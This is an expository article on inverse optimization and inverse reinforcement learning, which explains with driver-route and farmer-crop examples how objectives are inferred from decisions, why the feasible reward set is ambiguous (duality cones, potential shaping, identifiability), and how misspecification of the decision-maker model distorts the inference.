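# Inverse optimization and reward learning when the model of the decision-maker is wrong

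## Inferring what a decision-maker wants from what it does

In ordinary optimization, an analyst specifies an objective and constraints, and an algorithm finds the best decision. In inverse optimization, a branch of operations research, researchers start with decisions and infer the objective, and sometimes the constraints, that would make those decisions the best available. Reward learning is the counterpart in artificial intelligence. Researchers use human behaviour or judgements to infer the goal an AI system should pursue, often because nobody can write that goal down by hand. Both methods resemble revealed preference in economics, where people's preferences are inferred from their choices.

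Inferring what people want from what they do requires an assumption about how wants turn into actions. Inverse optimization offers precise guarantees on what an observer can learn from enough decisions, but each guarantee assumes a description of the decision-maker: what the person might be aiming at, which options were open, how accurately the observer saw the choice, and how well the person chose. Misspecification is a difference between that description and the process that produced the decisions. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, doubt that anyone will build a model of human behaviour entirely free of it, except perhaps in narrow domains. How much an observer can still conclude depends on which part of the description is wrong and how the observer will use the answer.

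### Forward and inverse problems

Suppose a driver cares about two things, time and distance, and chooses the route with the lowest value of

cost = minutes + w × kilometres.

The number w is how many extra minutes the driver would accept to save one kilometre. The forward problem is to predict the driver's route from w and a map. The inverse problem is to find w from the routes the driver has taken.

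On one trip, a driver takes the motorway (25 minutes, 30 km) instead of the town road (35 minutes, 20 km). If this choice minimizes minutes plus w times kilometres, then 25 + 30w is at most 35 + 20w, so w is at most 1. On another trip, the driver takes a country lane (24 minutes, 16 km) instead of a bypass (20 minutes, 24 km), which implies under the same assumption that w is at least 0.5. Together, the trips show only that w is between 0.5 and 1. This range is enough to predict that the driver will take a quicker road that saves 10 minutes and adds 5 km. But if the quicker road saves 9 minutes and adds 12 km, the observer can't predict the choice, because it depends on whether w is above or below 0.75.

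The general notation here follows *Inverse Optimization*, a review of the field by Chan, Mahmood and Zhu (2021). The forward problem is to choose a decision x that minimizes an objective f(x, θ) over a feasible set X(θ), which holds the options the decision-maker could have chosen. The symbol θ stands for the objective's unknown parameters (here w alone), and in some applications the constraints also depend on θ. The inverse problem is to find parameters θ under which the observed decisions are optimal or nearly so. The parameters that make a decision exactly optimal form its inverse-feasible set, which for the two trips together was the interval from 0.5 to 1.

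Chan and colleagues describe a real example involving drivers, a route recommendation system for long-haul truckers in the Swedish forest industry. Its cost function is a weighted sum of penalties for factors such as fuel, road quality, speed limits and driver safety, and the weights were unknown. The developers collected routes that drivers preferred between various origins and destinations, then solved an inverse problem for weights that made those routes as close to optimal as possible.

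A cost function applies to any map, including junctions that no driver in the data ever reached. Copying the drivers' turns would have been simpler, but it wouldn't help at those junctions. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a robotics text, uses the example of a robot that must cross a city quickly to argue that methods that infer a reward generalize better than mimicking the expert's actions. It also notes that several rewards can lead to the same optimal behaviour.

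### Decisions taken in sequence

A route is also a series of smaller decisions, one at each junction. Reinforcement learning's standard model for such a series is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states (junctions), a set of actions (the roads leaving each junction), and a transition function, which gives the probability of reaching each next state from the current state and action. It also has a distribution over starting states, a reward function R, which assigns a number to each step, and a discount rate γ, which is at most 1. A reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ to the power t, so with γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third as much as an immediate one.

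A policy is a rule that gives the probability of taking each action in each state. Its value is the expected sum of discounted rewards from following it, and an optimal policy is one with the highest value.

Operations research usually minimizes cost, while reinforcement learning maximizes reward. The two differ only in sign, so the driver's reward for a stretch of road is the negative of its cost. Most other terms in one field also have equivalents in the other.

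| Operations research | Reinforcement learning | The driver |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Reward, with the sign reversed | Minutes + w × kilometres |
| Feasible set | Choice set, or available actions | Routes open to the driver |
| Decision | Policy, or a trajectory produced by one | The route |
| Forward problem | Planning, or reinforcement learning | Finding the best route for a known w |
| Inverse problem | Inverse reinforcement learning | Finding w from routes |

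So far the driver has always picked the best route. Real drivers do not, and a single lapse can wreck an inference that treats every choice as exactly optimal. Many reward learning methods therefore use a softer behavioural model, the assumed rule linking what a person wants to what the person does. The most common of these is Boltzmann rationality, under which an option's probability is proportional to the exponential of its scaled reward. In a Markov decision process the probability of action a in state s is

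P(a | s) ∝ exp(β Q(s, a)),

where Q(s, a) is the expected discounted reward from taking a and acting optimally afterwards. The parameter β sets how closely choices follow reward. At β = 0 the person picks at random, and as β grows the behaviour approaches exact optimality.

Suppose a driver with w = 0.8 treats the first trip as a single choice between two whole routes. The motorway has a cost of 49 and the town road a cost of 51, a gap of 2. With β = 0.5, the odds in favour of the motorway are e to the power 1, so the driver takes it about 73 per cent of the time. With β = 2, the figure is 98 per cent. The size of the gap matters as much as β does. At β = 0.5, the driver makes a 2-minute mistake on roughly one trip in four, but a 20-minute mistake only about once in 22,000 trips. This pattern gives the model much of its appeal, since small errors are common in life and large ones rare, but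 it is also a strong assumption about what kind of errors people make.

### Two literatures on one problem

Geophysicists studied inverse problems before operations researchers did, because they could time seismic waves at the surface but could not measure the rock below. The first work on inverse shortest paths drew on that setting and on road traffic. In *On an instance of the inverse shortest paths problem*, Burton and Toint (1992) consider a road planner who has an estimated cost for every road in a network. Drivers take the route they consider shortest, and they may weigh time, distance and money in ways the planner's estimates do not capture. The planner observes some of the routes in use and wants to correct the estimates. Burton and Toint minimize the sum of squared changes to the costs while ensuring that no alternative to an observed route has a lower total cost.

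The number of alternative routes can grow exponentially with the size of the network, so the algorithm adds a constraint only when the current costs violate it. In a worked example with 13 roads, part of an observed route costs 30, while another path between the same two points costs 12. This violates the constraint that the observed route cost no more than any alternative, so the algorithm adjusts the road costs until the two paths cost the same.

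Ahuja and Orlin (2001), in *Inverse Optimization*, generalized this from routes to linear programs, which are problems with a linear objective and linear constraints. Given a cost vector c and a feasible decision, they look for the cost vector d nearest to c that makes the decision optimal. They proved that this inverse problem is also a linear program when distance is measured by either the weighted sum of the changes or the largest single change. Software that solves the forward problem can therefore solve the inverse one.

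In one of their applications, a transport authority knows the traffic pattern it wants and looks for the smallest tolls that would lead drivers to produce it. The mathematics is the same as for inference, but the authority chooses the parameters, so there is no true value to discover. Chan and colleagues separate such design problems from estimation problems, in which the parameters describe a real decision-maker. The distinction matters for reading the older theorems, because someone who wants to know what drivers care about needs the right cost vector, while a toll designer can use any that works.

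Early work typically sought an objective that exactly explained one decision or a few. Over the 2010s researchers turned to data sets with many decisions, where noise, inconsistent behaviour or unrecorded circumstances usually prevent any single objective from explaining every decision. They used a loss function to penalise each decision by how far it was from optimal, rather than requiring it to be exactly optimal. This literature is young; Mohajerin Esfahani, Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues (2015), in *Data-driven Inverse Optimization with Imperfect Information*, knew of only three earlier papers on the problem.

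Machine learning work on this problem began separately. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) sought to recover a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour in a Markov decision process. They characterized all the rewards for which a given policy is optimal and derived three algorithms. They saw two uses for this approach, teaching a machine a skill by example and finding out what reward a natural system, such as an animal, is optimizing. Later researchers added probabilistic models of behaviour, including Boltzmann rationality.

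Learning from human feedback then replaced demonstrations with judgements. People compare two outputs of a system, and developers fit a reward function that tends to give the preferred output the higher score. The usual model treats each comparison as a Boltzmann-rational choice between the two outputs. Developers train language models with rewards learned this way.

The two literatures have had little contact, which Chan and colleagues call "limited cross-pollination", although a Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions can be written as a linear program, so the methods that Ahuja and Orlin used can be applied to its inverse. More recently, *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Dong, 2026), a taxonomy of optimization models in AI, lists inverse reinforcement learning as a case of inverse optimization. The classification is mathematically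 sound, but it is less clear whether the guarantees of inverse optimization carry over, because operations researchers and AI developers often want different things from the answer.

### Predicting, recovering and acting

An observer may want to predict decisions, recover the objective behind them, or act well on what it infers. Papers on inverse optimization and reward learning tend to use the term "learning preferences" for all three, but success at one does not guarantee success at another.

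Prediction is the least demanding aim in one respect, because a wrong objective is good enough if it leads to the right forecasts. Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues aim for prediction, and they explain why it is hard to learn more than that. A strictly increasing transformation of an objective has the same minimizers, so a driver who minimized the square of the cost would take the same roads as one who minimized the cost. Decisions alone can at best reveal which options are optimal in each situation, not the objective function itself.

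Recovery matters when the objective itself is of interest. A transport authority that wants to know what a kilometre is worth to drivers needs more than a w that forecasts last year's trips. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), mention preference elicitation as a setting where knowing the reward is a goal in itself. They compute a probability distribution over rewards, which at least shows the remaining uncertainty. Skalse and Abate also focus mainly on recovery, but they count an inferred reward as close enough if it is in the same equivalence class as the true one, for instance because both rank all policies in the same order.

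Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that their algorithm produces a policy that performs about as well as the expert's, judged by the expert's own unknown reward, even though it may never find that reward. The driver's case suggests how this is possible. If a navigation system's routes average the same minutes and the same kilometres as the driver's own, they have the same average cost, whatever w is. This argument assumes that cost depends only on minutes and kilometres.

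It also takes the driver's performance as the benchmark, which may be too low. Kitaoka (2026), in *Outperformance Inverse Optimization*, objects that methods which try to reproduce suboptimal decisions end up with compromise weights, and looks instead for weights whose optimal solution beats the observed action in every component. For the driver, that would mean a route both quicker and shorter than the one taken, an improvement for any positive w. In experiments on synthetic and real data, the approach was better than existing methods at predicting solutions that outperform the observed actions.

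If a driver always misses the same turn, a good forecast of the driver's route includes the missed turn, but a good navigation system recommends taking the turn. To make that recommendation, the system's designer must decide that the driver misses the turn by mistake and not out of a preference for the longer road, and route data alone may not show which is true.

### Four sources of misfit

If the driver's true w on the first trip is 1.5, the town road costs 65 and the motorway costs 70, so a driver who fits the model would take the town road. But the observer's records show that the driver took the motorway, so the observer wrongly concludes that w is at most 1. Any of four faults in the model could have caused this error.

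**The true objective is outside the family.** The driver dreads a junction on the town road and would accept 8 extra minutes to avoid it. With the dread included, the town road's true cost is 73, so the motorway is the better choice. The observer's formula has no term for junctions, so the observer mistakes the dread for indifference to distance. This case violates realizability, the assumption that the true objective belongs to the family being searched.

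**The feasible set is wrong.** The driver's van is too tall for a bridge on the town road, so the driver has to take the motorway. The observer's map shows both routes as available, so the observer infers that the driver prefers the motorway.

**The measurements are noisy.** The driver took the town road, but the phone's location drifted and the mapping software assigned the trip to the motorway beside it.

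**The person does not optimize.** The driver took the motorway out of habit or misjudged the traffic, and so chose a route that was 5 minutes worse by the driver's own standard.

More data helps with only some of these problems. A stray location error will probably not recur on the next trip, but the low bridge will still be there, so a hundred more motorway trips will only make the observer more confident in its mistaken inference. Trips elsewhere may help. If they imply, say, that w is at least 1.2, then no value of w fits all the records, and the observer knows that something is wrong with the model but not what.

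Reward learning researchers have worried most about the last of the four. Skalse and Abate point to observable differences between human data and data generated from the standard behavioural models. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they found that very mild misspecification of the behavioural model can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward.

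In operations research, Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues group three of the four (model uncertainty, measurement noise and bounded rationality) as "imperfect information", which they regard as closer to the norm than the exception. They note that an outsider can easily mistake noise for bounded rationality, or the reverse. The distinction still matters for prediction. A forecaster should filter out noise because it obscures the driver's real decision, but should reproduce a habitual detour because it is part of the driver's behaviour.

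Their list leaves out the feasible set. Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues assume that the observer knows the decision-maker's constraints, which is a common assumption. According to *Behavior Learning (BL)* (2026), inverse reinforcement learning typically fixes the constraints and learns the reward, while a newer variant, inverse constrained reinforcement learning, does the reverse. Chan and colleagues report a similar division for linear models, where researchers generally estimate either the objective or the constraints and take the other as given. Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues also use the known constraints to evaluate decisions, since their suboptimality loss compares each observed decision with the best feasible one. If the map omits the low bridge, the loss may compare the van's route with one it could never have driven.

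## The set of objectives that explain a decision

The driver's two trips show that w is between 0.5 and 1, and studying them more closely cannot narrow that range. Most inverse problems leave a range like this. When the forward problem is a linear program, duality theory describes the range exactly for any number of parameters, and the same description applies to Markov decision processes. An observer can use it to work out which parts of an objective can be learned from behaviour and which remain undetermined even with perfect data and a correct model.

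### A cone of explanations

Early researchers found the inverse-feasible set by comparing the observed decision with every feasible alternative. Chan and colleagues note that this mostly confined them to network and integer problems, which have finitely many alternatives. Duality replaces these comparisons with a short certificate that the decision is optimal.

Write the forward problem as

maximize θᵀx subject to Ax ≤ b,

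where each row of A, with its entry in b, is one constraint. The requirement that quantities can't be negative supplies some of the rows. Suppose an observer can write θ as a sum of the rows of A with weights y that are all zero or positive, so that θ = Aᵀy. This condition is dual feasibility. Every feasible decision x then satisfies

θᵀx = yᵀAx ≤ yᵀb.

No feasible decision can score more than yᵀb, so an observed decision x̂ that reaches this bound must be optimal. The gap between the bound and the score of x̂ is yᵀ(b − Ax̂), the sum over constraints of each constraint's weight times the slack x̂ leaves in it. No term can be negative, so the gap is zero only if every constraint with slack has a weight of zero, a condition called complementary slackness. Conversely, the duality theorem of linear programming guarantees that suitable weights exist whenever x̂ is optimal.

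The inverse-feasible set of x̂ is therefore

{Aᵀy : y ≥ 0, with yᵢ = 0 for every constraint i that has slack at x̂}.

The set of objectives that explain x̂ is a cone, which means it contains every positive multiple of its members. Its edges come from the binding constraints, which x̂ meets with no slack, because each row of A points in the direction its constraint blocks. If the objective points between the blocked directions, the decision-maker can't improve on x̂ without breaking a constraint. The description of this cone is linear in θ and y, which is why Ahuja and Orlin could solve the inverse of a linear program as another linear program.

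Suppose a farmer plants x₁ hectares of wheat and x₂ hectares of beans, and an observer wants to know how much the farmer values a hectare of each. Water and labour limit the planting:

maximize θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ subject to x₁ + 2x₂ ≤ 4, 3x₁ + x₂ ≤ 7 and x ≥ 0.

The farmer plants 2 hectares of wheat and 1 of beans. This uses all the water (2 + 2 = 4) and all the labour (6 + 1 = 7). Both crops are in the ground, so neither of the limits at zero binds. The cone is

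θ = y₁(1, 2) + y₂(3, 1), with y₁ and y₂ at least zero.

Only the ratio of θ₁ to θ₂ affects the decision, so the observer can scale the weights to sum to 1. The edge (1, 2) becomes (1/3, 2/3) and the edge (3, 1) becomes (3/4, 1/4), so θ₁ can be anywhere in [1/3, 3/4]. If θ₁ were below 1/3, the farmer would do better to plant only beans, and if it were above 3/4, only wheat.

The next year, water and labour are plentiful, and the only limit is 3 hectares of land: x₁ + x₂ ≤ 3 and x ≥ 0. The farmer plants 3 hectares of wheat and no beans. The land limit binds, and so does the limit that keeps x₂ from going below zero, which gives the cone

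θ = y₁(1, 1) + y₂(0, −1).

Every vector in this cone has θ₁ at least as large as θ₂, so θ₁ is at least 1/2 when the weights sum to 1. The two years together restrict θ₁ to [1/2, 3/4].

How much the observer learns from a decision depends on which constraints bind. If the farmer had planted 1 hectare of wheat and 1.5 of beans in the first year, only the water limit would bind, and the cone would shrink to a single ray with θ₁ = 1/3. If the farmer had planted 1 hectare of each, no constraint would bind, and the cone would contain only θ = 0, which is useless to the observer. A small error in measuring a planting of (2, 1) could produce the same result by placing the measured point just inside the boundary. The calculation also assumes that the observer's list of constraints is complete. If a limit were missing, the cone would have the wrong edges.

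### Why zero always fits

The zero vector belongs to every inverse-feasible set, because a farmer who values nothing is equally content with every plan. In the derivation, it corresponds to setting all the multipliers y to zero. A solver that looks for any θ meeting the conditions may return it. Zattoni Scroccaro, Atasoy and Mohajerin Esfahani (2023), in *Learning in Inverse Optimization*, exclude it by requiring θ to have length 1. This rules out no other preferences, because multiplying an objective by a positive number doesn't change which decisions are best. The rule that the farmer's weights sum to 1 also excludes the zero vector.

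In a Markov decision process, normalizing the rewards doesn't rule out every trivial solution. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) require the rewards to be nonnegative and sum to 1, but this still allows a reward that is the same for every state and action, which makes every policy optimal. Many less obvious rewards also make every policy optimal, and they can be identified from the linear programming form of the problem.

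### Sequential decisions as a linear program

A policy affects the total reward only through how often it leads to each state and action. The occupancy measure d(s, a) records this as a discounted frequency:

d(s, a) = (1 − γ) × Σₜ γᵗ × Prob(state s and action a at time t).

The factor 1 − γ makes the frequencies sum to 1. A policy's value, multiplied by the same factor, is then the sum of r(s, a) d(s, a) over all states and actions, which is linear in d.

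Not every set of frequencies is possible, because a driver can leave a junction only as often as the driver arrives there. If μ(s′) is the probability of starting in state s′, then for every s′

Σₐ d(s′, a) = (1 − γ) μ(s′) + γ Σₛ,ₐ P(s′ | s, a) d(s, a).

The left side counts departures from s′, and the right side counts starts and arrivals there. A d ≥ 0 satisfies these flow constraints exactly when it is the occupancy measure of some policy. The observer can recover that policy by dividing d(s, a) by the total frequency of state s. Finding the best policy is therefore a linear program with one variable for each state-action pair and one flow constraint for each state.

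The inverse problem follows by the same steps as for the farmer. Junca and Leiva (2025), in *Apprenticeship learning with prior beliefs using inverse optimization*, set it out for costs instead of rewards, building on a formulation that Erkin and colleagues gave in 2010. The observed decision is now the expert's occupancy measure. The flow constraints are equations, so they always bind, and their multipliers can have either sign. The other binding constraints are the limits d(s, a) ≥ 0 for the pairs that the expert never uses. Adding up the binding constraints gives every reward under which the expert is optimal:

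r(s, a) = v(s) − γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′) − g(s, a),

where g(s, a) is at least zero everywhere and exactly zero for every pair the expert uses.

The multiplier v(s) is the value of being in state s under the reward r, at least for the states the expert visits. The multiplier g(s, a) is the loss from taking action a in state s instead of the best action. For any choice of v and any nonnegative losses for the unused actions, the formula gives a reward that explains the behaviour perfectly.

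Reinforcement learning researchers usually call this set the feasible reward set. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use a slightly stricter version of the same formula for problems with a fixed number of steps, requiring the expert's policy to be optimal even in states it never reaches. *Randomized algorithms and PAC bounds for inverse reinforcement learning in continuous spaces* (2024) extends the derivation to continuous states and actions. The description of the ambiguity from operations research therefore also applies in reinforcement learning. It is exact and assumes nothing about the reward except that the expert is optimal for it.

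### Potential shaping

The v terms in the formula correspond to a change to the reward that Ng and colleagues studied in 1999, now known as potential shaping. It adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where the potential Φ assigns a number to each state. Over a whole trajectory, the amount added on entering a state cancels the amount subtracted on leaving it. Only −Φ(s₀) remains, where s₀ is the starting state, which no policy can change.

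For a driver with γ = 0.9, let Φ be 10 at one junction and 0 everywhere else. The altered reward adds 9 for taking a road into the junction and subtracts 10 for taking any road out of it. The subtraction comes one step later, so it is discounted to 9 and the two cancel. A driver who likes reaching this junction and dislikes leaving it therefore takes the same roads as one who doesn't care about it.

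The flow constraints show that this is the same freedom as the choice of v. Multiply each state's constraint by a number v(s) and add all the constraints together. After the terms are rearranged, the result is

Σₛ,ₐ d(s, a) [v(s) − γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′)] = (1 − γ) Σₛ μ(s) v(s).

The right side doesn't depend on d. A reward equal to the expression in square brackets therefore gives every policy the same return, so adding it to any other reward leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. The expression is potential shaping with Φ = −v, averaged over the possible next states. These rewards make up the row space of the flow constraints, which is the set of all linear combinations of the constraints' rows. A constant reward is the special case in which v is the same in every state.

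With 10 states and 4 actions, the reward has 40 entries. The 10 flow constraints are linearly independent, so their row space has 10 dimensions. Changes to the reward within this space don't affect behaviour, so observing choices in this environment cannot recover 10 of the reward's 40 degrees of freedom. It cannot recover the reward's positive scale either.

If the expert is exactly optimal, the other 30 dimensions aren't determined either. An expert who visits all 10 states and takes one action in each leaves 30 actions unused, and the loss g(s, a) of each could be any nonnegative number. The data therefore only put bounds on these dimensions.

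A model in which people choose imperfectly can extract more from the same person. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, assume that the expert maximizes reward plus a bonus for randomness, equal to a weight α times the entropy of the choice. This is a close relative of Boltzmann rationality, and under it the expert takes every action with some positive probability. A slightly worse action is slightly rarer, so the probabilities reveal how much worse it is. Cao and colleagues prove that for any choice of v, exactly one reward both explains the policy π and gives the states those values:

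r(s, a) = α log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′).

In each of the 10 states, the four probabilities sum to 1, so the policy supplies 30 independent numbers. That leaves 40 − 30 = 10 unknowns, one for each state. If α is known, potential shaping is the only remaining ambiguity. If it isn't, the observer can't tell a person with strong preferences and a large α from one with weak preferences and a small α, so the scale of the rewards is also unknown. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to much more general spaces of states and actions, and adds that behaviour doesn't constrain rewards for state-action pairs that the policy never visits.

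The behavioural model alone turns the 30 bounds into 30 exact numbers. The observer infers the size of a preference from how often people make mistakes, so the numbers are right only if people make mistakes in the way the model assumes.

Richer feedback doesn't remove the ambiguity caused by potential shaping. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) shows that two rewards give proportional total returns on every possible trajectory from the start exactly when they differ only by rescaling, potential shaping with a potential of zero at the start, and changes to transitions that can never occur. Even if a driver could state the total worth of every possible journey, the rewards of individual roads would remain undetermined.

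### When the ambiguity matters

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) calls a reward partially identifiable when several rewards fit the same policy, and works out this ambiguity for optimal, Boltzmann-rational and entropy-maximizing experts. Rewards that differ only by potential shaping rank policies identically as long as the environment stays the same, so the difference does no harm to an observer who only wants to predict or plan in that environment.

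This ambiguity can do harm as soon as the environment changes. Suppose an observer has picked the altered reward for the driver, with 9 for entering the junction and −10 for leaving it, and has stored the 9 as a reward for taking the roads that lead there. Roadworks now divert one of those roads so that it ends somewhere else. The recovered reward still gives 9 for taking that road, but the driver no longer incurs the −10 afterwards, so the observer predicts that the driver will make a detour to use it. If the observer had stored the 9 as a reward for arriving at the junction, the diversion would have removed both the reward and the penalty. The original data are equally consistent with both ways of storing it.

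Cao and colleagues connect this to Robert Lucas's 1976 criticism of economic forecasting. Lucas argued that people's decision rules change when policy changes, so a model fitted to the old rules can't predict the effects of a new policy. A reward is supposed to solve this problem because it should stay fixed while the environment varies. However, only the right member of the feasible set stays fixed, and knowing the set isn't enough to identify that member.

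### Learning the whole set

One response is to estimate the whole set and postpone the choice. Metelli and colleagues study how much data this takes when the observer can query both the environment and the expert in any state. They count an estimate as accurate to within ε if every reward in the true set lies within ε of some reward in the estimated set, and the reverse. With S states, A actions and H steps, any algorithm that achieves this with probability at least 1 − δ needs, in the worst case, a number of samples of at least the order of

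(H³SA / ε²) × (S + log(1/δ)).

They also prove that sampling every state and action equally often comes within logarithmic factors of this bound. For large S, doubling the number of states roughly quadruples the data required. Collecting this much data is feasible for a small grid, but not for a road network with a million junctions.

Their analysis also assumes that rewards can depend freely on the state, the action and the time step. Under this assumption, a small error in the estimated transitions produces only a small error in the set. Restricting the rewards can make the set smaller, but Metelli and colleagues show that three common restrictions remove this stability. One is to let the reward depend only on the state. Suppose the expert's action leads to one of two outcomes with probability slightly above one half, and the observer estimates that probability to be slightly below one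 half. To explain the same action, the observer may have to reverse the ranking of the two outcomes, which puts the estimated set far from the true one however small the error was. With unrestricted rewards, a small bonus for the action could have compensated for the error.

In large problems, researchers usually describe each state and action by a short list of features, as the driver's formula does with minutes and kilometres. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?*, show that this isn't enough to make the set learnable. They study linear Markov decision processes, in which both rewards and transitions are linear in known features. Even if the expert never randomizes and the observer can ask for the expert's action in any state, the number of questions must grow in proportion to the number of states, because the set depends on the expert's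 action in every state and those actions can't be predicted from the features. If the observer already knows the expert's policy, the bound depends on the number of features instead of the number of states.

The choice of features can also leave the set without a useful objective. Lazzati and colleagues show that the zero reward is the only member of the set if, at every step, no linear function of the features can separate the expert's actions from those the expert did not take. The family of objectives is then too small to explain the behaviour.

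*Reward Compatibility* (2025) finds the same inefficiency for large state spaces and also defines the set for experts who are suboptimal within stated limits. Lazzati and colleagues introduced an alternative, which is to test one candidate reward at a time instead of describing the whole set. The test measures how far the expert falls short of the best policy under that reward. For linear Markov decision processes, they give an algorithm for this test that needs an amount of data independent of the number of states. The observer still has to decide which rewards to test.

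### Choosing one objective from the set

Most methods need a single objective to predict a new decision or plan an action. Researchers have proposed many rules for choosing one, and each rule adds information that is not in the data.

The classical rule in operations research, which Chan and colleagues describe in its usual form, is to choose the parameter nearest to an initial guess from all those that make the observed decision optimal. Suppose the observer guessed that the farmer's θ₁ was 0.4. Both years' data together require at least 0.5, so the rule returns 0.5. If the guess had been 0.6, the rule would have returned 0.6, and the data would not have affected the estimate. When the guess lies outside the set of parameters that explain the data, the rule always returns a point on the set's boundary, where the person is indifferent between the observed decision and some other. At θ₁ =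 0.5, for example, every way of filling the 3 hectares in the second year is equally good, so the observer can no longer explain why the farmer planted only wheat.

Junca and Leiva apply the same idea to Markov decision processes and relax it to allow for experts who are not optimal. They look for a cost function near the prior guess and a policy that, under that cost, is optimal and does at least as well as the expert. Without the term for the prior guess, their problem reduces to a standard form of apprenticeship learning.

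Maximum margin rules need no prior guess. They choose the objective under which the observed decision beats the alternatives by the largest margin. Ng and Russell used such a rule in 2000 to choose among rewards. In the version by Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues, the required margin grows with an alternative's distance from the observed decision. Their solution is the incenter of the cone, the direction that makes the largest possible angle with the cone's boundary. For the farmer, the cone runs between the directions (1, 1) and (3, 1), and the incenter bisects the angle between them, at θ₁ ≈ 0.618.

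Another central point is the circumcenter, which minimizes the largest angle to any member of the cone. Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues credit Besbes and colleagues with the proof that it gives the best worst-case regret, where regret is the value lost, measured by the true objective, when someone acts on the chosen one. The circumcenter and incenter coincide for the farmer, but they can differ when there are three or more parameters. The circumcenter protects against the worst true objective in the cone, while the incenter protects against errors in the data, which would move the cone's sides. The circumcenter can also be harder to compute, since even checking how good a candidate is can require solving an NP-hard problem, one for which no efficient general method is known. If the cone has an interior, the incenter is the solution of a convex program, which standard software can solve when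 the alternatives are few enough to list. With particular choices of distance and features, this program is the same as maximum margin planning, a 2006 method from robotics and machine learning.

Kim and colleagues choose the reward that maximizes the gap between the demonstrators and a baseline policy that they know or assume to be much worse. This rules out constant rewards, which give a gap of zero. But the gap is linear in the reward, so the largest gap occurs at a corner of the set. If the baseline for the farmer is to plant nothing, the rule returns θ₁ = 0.75, the upper end of the range. Kim and colleagues also describe an optional penalty that can push the choice away from the boundary.

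Suppose a third field can take either 2 hectares of wheat or 3 hectares of beans. The farmer prefers the wheat if 2θ₁ is greater than 3θ₂, that is, if θ₁ is above 0.6. All the rules in the table fit both years' decisions perfectly, but they give different predictions for this field.

| Rule | θ₁ | Predicted crop in the third field |
|---|---|---|
| Closest to a prior guess of 0.4 | 0.5 | Beans |
| Incenter | 0.618 | Wheat |
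| Average of the range | 0.625 | Wheat |
| Largest gap over planting nothing | 0.75 | Wheat |

Averaging depends on a choice of prior, so it is less neutral than it looks. Lazzati and Metelli (2025) prove in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* that a prior which treats all rewards within fixed limits as equally likely can make some policies more likely than others. In the farmer's first year, for example, if every θ₁ between 0 and 1 is equally likely, then before any observation the probability is 1/3 for planting only beans, 5/12 for the mixture and 1/4 for planting only wheat. An observer who chooses this prior to express ignorance of the farmer's values is therefore also forecasting the farmer's behaviour.

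Lazzati and Metelli construct priors that give equal weight to every policy the expert might show, and derive the average reward in closed form. For an optimal, deterministic expert, the average reward after rescaling is 1 for the expert's action in each visited state and 0 for every other action there. For the entropy-maximizing expert, it is log π(a | s), which is Cao and colleagues' formula with α = 1 and every v(s) set to zero. In both cases, the average rewards doing what the expert did and does not represent what the expert was trying to reach.

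In their simulations on a 10 × 10 grid, the expert moves right for a few steps and then stops. The researchers then reverse the controls, so the action for "right" moves left. An agent that plans with the average reward tries to repeat the expert's actions, even though they now lead the other way. The average reward may be the fairest summary of what the demonstrations support when nothing else is known, but it doesn't recover the expert's destination.

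Some methods make the choice implicitly. Cao and colleagues point out that a common form of maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning in effect treats v as constant, which assumes a myopic expert who considers only the immediate reward of each action. The reward it returns may fit the data perfectly, but it counts all the future benefits the expert expected from an action as part of that action's immediate reward.

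### What narrows the set

The farmer's second year was informative because the constraints had changed. Under the first year's limits, a farmer with the same values would have planted (2, 1) again, and the cone would have stayed the same. The exception is a farmer whose values lie exactly on the cone's edge, who might switch to an equally good plan and so reveal the indifference. Otherwise, if a decision-maker optimizes exactly under fixed constraints, an observer learns nothing new after the first decision.

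The same limit applies to rewards. Watching a person in one environment for longer gives an observer a more accurate estimate of the policy, but it doesn't remove the ambiguity due to potential shaping. Cao and colleagues prove that the observer can recover the reward up to a constant if the same entropy-maximizing person acts under two sufficiently different sets of transition probabilities, or with two different discount rates in a suitable environment. Each environment has its own flow constraints, so each has its own 10-dimensional space of shaping terms in the 40-dimensional space of rewards. A wrong reward fits the behavior in both environments only if its difference from the true reward lies in both spaces. Constant rewards always lie in both, and they are the only rewards that do when the environments differ enough.

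*Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes how policies from two environments can still fail to identify the reward. This happens if a potential in the first environment changes the reward in exactly the same way as a potential in the second. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives necessary and sufficient conditions for identifying the reward from two or three experts who share it but act in different environments.

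A small change of environment does little to narrow the set of rewards that explain the behavior. Suppose the second environment differs from the first only in where one road leads. A potential changes the reward identically in both as long as its expected value at the end of that road is the same before and after the change. This condition is a single equation on the potential's 10 values, so at least 9 of the 10 dimensions remain. People rarely move between environments that differ in most of their transitions, and an AI developer who collects demonstrations in one fixed setting has no such variation. Data for inverse optimization often includes variation, since a transport planner sees many origins and destinations, and a grid operator sees different demand every hour. This is largely why inverse optimization estimates tighten with more data.

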